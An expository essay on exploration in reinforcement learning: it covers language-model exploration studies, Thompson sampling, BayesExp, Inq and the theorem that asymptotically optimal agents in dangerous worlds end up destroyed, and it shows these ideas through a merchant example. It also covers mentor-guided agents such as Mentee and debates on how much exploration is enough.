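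In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues had three language models play slot machines described in words. Under most versions of the prompt, the models did not explore reliably. They often stopped pulling the best lever altogether after a few early rounds, much as Rothschild's seller abandoned the better price. Only one arrangement worked well, in which GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step and received a summary of each lever's results instead of the raw history.

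While the levers tested whether the models would try an uncertain option, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether models would challenge an explanation. In their task, which comes from research on children, certain objects switch on a machine. Sometimes any one of these objects is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. The models usually worked out the first kind of rule but had much more trouble with the second, even when the evidence for it was equally good. Adults show a similar bias.

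Suppose the machine needs objects A and B together, and an agent puts each object on it separately. Nothing happens, as would be the case if no object had any effect. Repeating these trials would not help. The agent would have to test A and B together, but an agent that has considered only single causes sees no reason to do so. GX-Chen and colleagues improved the results by having the model explicitly list possible rules and eliminate those the evidence contradicted.

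An agent may also identify what it should test and then not test it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) found that models from Google's Gemma 2 family often described a sensible strategy correctly, then chose the action that had given the best rewards so far. Training the models on the results of their own decisions made them explore more, though still less than they should have.

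## Ways to make an agent test its beliefs, and what they cost

A trader with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5 per cent credence in T never sails if she always takes the action with the highest expected reward. To make her test her belief, a designer has to give her a different rule for choosing actions. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which differ in how soon she sails, how much she loses if M is true, and what happens to her if the sea holds a danger she doesn't know about.

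### Random trials and optimism

The simplest rule, ε-greedy, is to take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the one that looks best. If the trader sails at random in 5 per cent of seasons, she waits 20 seasons on average for her first voyage and has a 13 per cent chance of not having sailed after 40. If M is true, she also wastes one season in twenty forever, however sure she becomes.

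She can reduce this waste by sailing less often as time passes, but if the rate falls too fast, she may never sail. If she sails in season t with probability 1/t, starting in the second season, the chance that she has not sailed by the end of season n is 1/n, which shrinks to zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the chance that she never sails is one half.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that even on the slower schedule, she can miss something rare. Suppose the African market opens only in seasons 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Her chances of sailing in those seasons are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so she has a 29 per cent chance of missing every opening.

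Random trials also tend to be too short. Suppose African buyers distrust strangers, so a merchant profits only from her third consecutive voyage onwards. A merchant who sails at random in 5 per cent of seasons waits about 8,400 seasons on average to complete three voyages in a row. Leike explains that an agent must keep exploring for a whole effective horizon at a time, the number of periods that account for nearly all of its discounted future reward. At γ = 0.9, that is about 29 seasons.

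An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet rejected. An optimistic trader would sail in her first season, because she would expect to earn more if T is true than by staying at home. If she rejects any hypothesis whose credence falls below 1 per cent, she will stop sailing for good if her first voyage loses money. That limits her losses if M is true, but if T is true she has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting it after one voyage. A lower cut-off would make this mistake less likely but the test more expensive.

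Another kind of optimism adds a bonus to an action's estimated value, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. This works well for slot machines, where the agent can count its pulls of each lever. It has no obvious equivalent in a world where the agent may never face the same situation twice.

### Thompson sampling and BayesExp

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933, chooses actions as follows:

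1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current credence.
2. Follow the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, for one effective horizon.
3. Update on everything observed, and draw again.

The trader draws T 5 per cent of the time and then sails as though she were sure of it. When she draws M, she stays at home and learns nothing, so her credence in T doesn't fall and she will eventually draw T. Leike gives the general reasoning. If the agent acts on a hypothesis that predicts too much reward, the disappointing results count against it. The agent may learn nothing by acting on a hypothesis that predicts too little, but it will sometimes draw a more optimistic one and find that the rewards are higher than it thought.

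BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, looks for information directly. It calculates the most it could expect to learn over the next effective horizon. If that amount is above a threshold, it spends the horizon exploring in the way it expects to be most informative. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The threshold falls over time, so the agent eventually investigates smaller uncertainties too.

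The agent measures what it learns in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely. A trader with a 5 per cent credence in T is already fairly sure that T is false, so finding out for certain would give her only 0.286 bits on average. A single voyage would give her an average of 0.115 bits, because its result can mislead her, and a season at home would give her none.

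To compare the two methods, suppose that both kinds of trader reconsider after every season instead of committing themselves for a full horizon:

| Voyages so far | Credence in T | Average wait for the next voyage under Thompson sampling | Expected information from a voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 seasons | 0.115 bits |
| One profit | 32% | 3.1 seasons | 0.471 bits |
| Two profits | 81% | 1.2 seasons | 0.345 bits |
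| Three profits | 97% | 1.0 seasons | 0.061 bits |
| One loss | 0.6% | 172 seasons | 0.015 bits |

If T is true, the trader who uses Thompson sampling will probably make a profit on each of her first three voyages. If she does, she takes about 24 seasons on average to become 97 per cent sure of T. She spends nearly all of that time at home, waiting to draw T for the first time.

Suppose BayesExp's threshold in season t is 0.3/√t bits. It falls below 0.115 in season 7, so the trader sails then. After a profit, she expects more information from another voyage than she did from the first, so she sails again in seasons 8 and 9. If all three voyages make a profit, she is 97 per cent sure of T by the end of season 9. She then stops exploring but keeps sailing because she now expects to make a profit.

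If bad luck makes the first voyage lose money, the Thompson sampler waits 172 seasons on average before she tries again, and the BayesExp trader waits until season 424. Neither gives up for good, unlike the trader who maximised expected reward. If M is true, these long waits keep their losses small.

If the Thompson sampler kept to each draw for a full horizon of 29 seasons, she would spend 551 seasons at home on average before she first drew T. She would then almost certainly settle the question in a single run of voyages. She would also learn whether a merchant has to come back several times before buyers trust her.

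Inq, short for "inquisitive", is similar to BayesExp, but instead of using a threshold, it explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. It considers bursts of exploration of every length. Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward altogether, so they explore for as long as they have anything left to learn.

### What these agents can guarantee

In every computable environment, Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp close the gap to the best available value that AIXI can leave open, but in different senses:

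| Form of asymptotic optimality | What shrinks to zero | Agent that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 | Inq |
| In mean | The expected gap in each period | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The average gap over all periods so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp |

The strong form of optimality implies both the weak form and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. An agent that acts badly in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and perfectly otherwise, is weakly optimal because its bad periods make up a shrinking share of the total. It is not optimal in mean, because the gap returns in every bad period. An agent that divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and acts badly throughout the kth block with probability 1/k is optimal in mean, because its expected gap shrinks to zero. It is not weakly optimal, because it will have infinitely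 many bad blocks, and by the end of each one its average gap is at least a half.

Some papers, including *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. But Leike's theorem proves that it is optimal in mean, and *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) also classifies it that way.

Inq has to explore at random, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal. If a deterministic agent stops exploring, the world may later improve without its noticing. If it never stops, then in a world where exploring only wastes reward, it stands to lose a fixed share of its future reward at the start of every long trial, so its expected reward keeps falling short of the best possible. Inq avoids both problems because its probability of exploring shrinks towards zero but it never stops exploring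 completely. Lattimore and Hutter's proof covers discounting by a constant factor γ, as in the trader's case, and similar schemes.

These guarantees include no time limit, and Leike notes that in such general environments nobody can promise that an agent will be nearly optimal within a reasonable number of steps. He also shows that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, Thompson sampling's total loss compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step shrinks to zero.

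### Tests in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested simplified versions of several of these agents in small simulated mazes, most of them 10 by 10 tiles. An agent started in a corner and could see only whether the tiles next to it were walls. It lost 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. Each maze had a dispenser that looked like any empty tile but gave the agent 100 points three quarters of the time when it stood there, so the best plan was to find the dispenser and stay on it.

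The researchers used a Bayesian agent with a limited set of hypotheses in place of AIXI. The agent looked six steps ahead by simulating possible futures, with a discount factor of 0.99. They averaged the scores over 50 runs.

The Bayesian agent earned significantly more reward when it was unsure about every tile in the maze than when it knew where the walls were and had to find only the dispenser. The added uncertainty gave it more reason to explore. Both versions had mostly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In an example with a larger maze of 20 by 20 tiles, the agent explored much of the maze but settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

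Thompson sampling usually did worse than the Bayesian agent, although it has the better long-run guarantee. Such a guarantee does not predict which agent will be ahead after a few hundred steps. Each time Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis about where the dispenser was, it tried to walk there and wait, which is a slow way to search a maze. If the hypothesized location was more than six steps away, it couldn't plan far enough ahead to do anything useful. The gap narrowed when both agents looked ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds to choose each move, because Thompson sampling needs less computation. The results therefore reflect the limits of the planning program as well as the method of exploration.

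Aslanides and colleagues also tested three knowledge-seeking agents. One sought changes in its own beliefs. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. The other two sought observations they considered improbable, which made them vulnerable to noise. If a tile displays 20 random bits, each pattern has a probability of about one in a million, so such an agent may watch the tile forever without learning anything. In some mazes these two stayed at the dispenser because its random payouts were the only thing left that they couldn't predict.

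Catt reports that in other simulated mazes, Inq did better than BayesExp and Thompson sampling. None of these mazes had traps, so the results don't show how the methods perform when a wrong step is fatal.

### Trying everything includes trying the trap

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* that an asymptotically optimal agent in a dangerous world will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their one assumption about the world, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action leads towards receiving almost the maximum reward forever.

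Suppose a strongly optimal agent has jumped off a certain cliff a hundred times, survived but gained nothing, and decided never to jump again. Some computable world is exactly like the real one except that the 101st jump brings maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds, so it would refuse to jump in the second world too. The gap between the value it gets there and the value it could get by jumping would never close. The agent would then not be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, contrary to the assumption. It therefore has to jump again, and the same argument applies after every later jump.

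Cohen and colleagues call this result the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers any course of action a computer program could specify, for any number of steps, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already expected maximum reward would lose nothing by ignoring the cliff.

The theorem follows quickly. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero. It can escape only if, after some time, it never again has a recognisable chance of destroying itself. The researchers call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can lose the means to destroy itself only by losing much of its ability to act. They acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had such means.

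Weakly optimal agents will also be destroyed, unless the share of periods in which they could be destroyed approaches zero. Both results are consistent with the agent's optimality guarantee, because an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal.

Suppose the trader tries an unfamiliar sea route at random, with probability 1/t in each season t from the second onward. If the route always sinks the ship, her chance of being alive after season n is 1/n. If it leads to a good market instead, her chance of not having found the market by then is also 1/n. With probability 1/t², she has an even chance of never trying the route, which would save her in the first case but leave the market undiscovered in the second. Any schedule that is certain to uncover every false belief of this kind is also certain to sink her if the route is deadly.

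Cohen presented the result on the forum LessWrong, in *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, and readers questioned how far it applies. One pointed out that the guarantee covers worlds whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and that a person who knows the laws won't change can do very well without trying everything. Cohen answered that a person can only be fairly sure the laws won't change, and that more ordinary kinds of uncertainty still force an agent to give up some knowledge or risk destroying itself.

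Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, argued in the same discussion that some exploration is safe. He tries new foods without knowing whether he will like them, but he is confident that they won't poison him. A trader could test a new ship within sight of her harbour. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that must eventually try everything, including things they have good reason to think deadly. An agent that explores only where it expects no lasting harm gives up that guarantee.

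### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward, like any Bayesian agent. At other times it lets the mentor choose the action and learns from the result. The more information it expects to gain from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to hand over control.

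Mentee has two proven guarantees, each holding with probability 1. Its probability of handing over control shrinks to zero, so it needs less and less of the mentor's time. In the long run, its policy is also worth at least as much as the mentor's and, unlike a pure imitator's, may be worth more.

Both guarantees depend on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. The answer to the trader's question about Africa would give her only 0.286 bits on average, so she can't expect to learn 0.1 bits from her mentor every season forever. As the expected information falls towards zero, Mentee's predictions of what would happen if the mentor acted become accurate. It then also knows what the mentor's policy is worth, so it would notice if its own policy earned less, and change it.

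The agent's makers must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear, but the mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an existing program that is safe but not very good at the task. Mentee must also give the mentor's true policy and the true environment some prior probability, and its far-sightedness must not grow without limit.

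The experiments placed Mentee in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles with traps. Dispensers gave 1 point three quarters of the time, and an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into a trap. The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were, though a mentor is meant to provide that help.

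The guarantees don't make Mentee safe in general. It never takes a risk in order to learn, but it may still enter a trap because it wrongly expects a reward there.

These guarantees also do not ensure that a false belief will disappear, because the trader can correct only the beliefs that her mentor's behaviour tests. Suppose her mentor is a merchant who always stays at home. She soon learns to predict him, stops asking for his help, and earns exactly as much as he does. Both guarantees hold, but her credence in T is still 5 per cent. If he sailed to Africa in one season out of ten, she would learn whether T is true and could then sail every season and earn more than he does.

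Vanessa Kosoy studied a simpler setting, in which the agent can see everything relevant about its situation and there are only finitely many situations. Her agent takes an action in a situation only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. As Cohen and colleagues describe her result, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. This guarantee is stronger than Mentee's, but it doesn't hold in a world where no situation ever recurs exactly.

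Other researchers have proposed letting a mentor veto dangerous actions while the agent explores for itself. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognise dangerous actions. But in a complicated world, the mentor may have avoided some disasters only because he never thought of the actions that cause them, so he may not recognise the danger when the agent tries one.

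### How much exploration is enough

When Leike and Hutter published their theorem on dogmatic priors, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong said that an agent that explores everything will learn the truth if it survives, but almost certainly won't survive. An agent with a dogmatic prior, he said, will survive for a long time but remain trapped in its false belief. He hoped someone could find a minimum rate of exploration between the two.

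Wei Dai thought no such rate could exist independently of the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit every observation so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is. But an agent that had to run it with a probability of 1 per cent a year would have a 63 per cent chance of running it within a century, whether it gave the first theory a credence of one in a billion or 99 per cent. Dai again preferred to rely on a good prior.

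Armstrong replied that changing the rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory, but that it might be easier to find a rate that works for most priors than to ensure that a prior leads to sensible exploration. Dai objected that they are not equivalent, because a prior can make an agent explore more after one set of observations and less after another, while a rate is a single number. Armstrong then limited his claim to agents with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of their environment, and argued that people would at least find a rate easier to understand.

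Dai's example shows that no fixed rate is right for every case, but his alternative requires a prior nobody knows how to specify. When Cohen presented his theorem, Dai asked why not simply build an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior. Cohen replied that almost any policy does this under some universal prior, so the requirement does little to determine how much the agent will explore. He agreed that such an agent strikes a better balance than an asymptotically optimal one, but that balance may still not be right, so he would still give the agent a mentor.

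*Exploration Potential* (2016) defines a measure of how much exploring an agent has left to do. For each hypothesis, there is a policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Exploration potential is the average difference between what each of these policies would earn under its hypothesis and what the agent now expects it to earn, weighted by the agent's credences in the hypotheses.

For the trader, the best policy under T is to sail every season. It would earn 2 a season if T were true, but she expects it to earn only 0.1, so the difference is 1.9. The best policy under M is to stay at home, which earns 1 either way, so there is no difference. Her exploration potential is 0.05 × 1.9, or 0.095, and it stays at that value as long as she stays at home. A journey that showed her which hypothesis is true would reduce it to zero.

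This measure ignores facts that make no difference to reward. If the trader also wondered whether the roofs in the African market were red or brown, her exploration potential would be the same, though a knowledge-seeking agent in her place would want to find out. *Exploration Potential* proves that an agent learns to act optimally in the long run if and only if its exploration potential goes to zero.

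But the measure does not settle the dispute, because it depends on the prior. At a credence of 0.1 per cent in T, the trader's exploration potential is only about 0.002, and at a credence of zero it is zero, even though she is still wrong. The measure also ignores the downsides of exploring. If the journey might kill her, it would still be 0.095, and she would have to decide separately whether to take the risk.

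### When a trial differs from the real thing

All these methods assume that what happens in a trial is a good guide to what would happen if the agent acted the same way in earnest. This assumption can fail when other people can predict the agent's policy, as with the random thief who applied to be a security guard. It can also fail because the agent behaves differently in other ways when it is exploring.

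Suppose merchants from the trader's home town lose money in Africa if they visit only occasionally, because other ships are always cheaper, but do well if they move there for good. She sails at random and loses money. She then sails for 29 seasons in a row, as a patient explorer should, and loses money again because she has kept her shop at home in case the voyages fail. Both M and the hypothesis that settled merchants do well there predict these losses equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many such trials she makes.

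Exploration can also make a venture look better than it is, but this error sometimes corrects itself. If rival merchants tolerate an occasional visitor but undercut a regular one, her trials will look profitable, she will start sailing every season, and she will soon learn from her losses that she was wrong. Trials that make a good venture look bad mislead her for longer, because they give her no reason to go back. To find out whether settling in Africa pays, she would have to sell her shop, which she may not be able to buy back, or ask a merchant who has already sold his.
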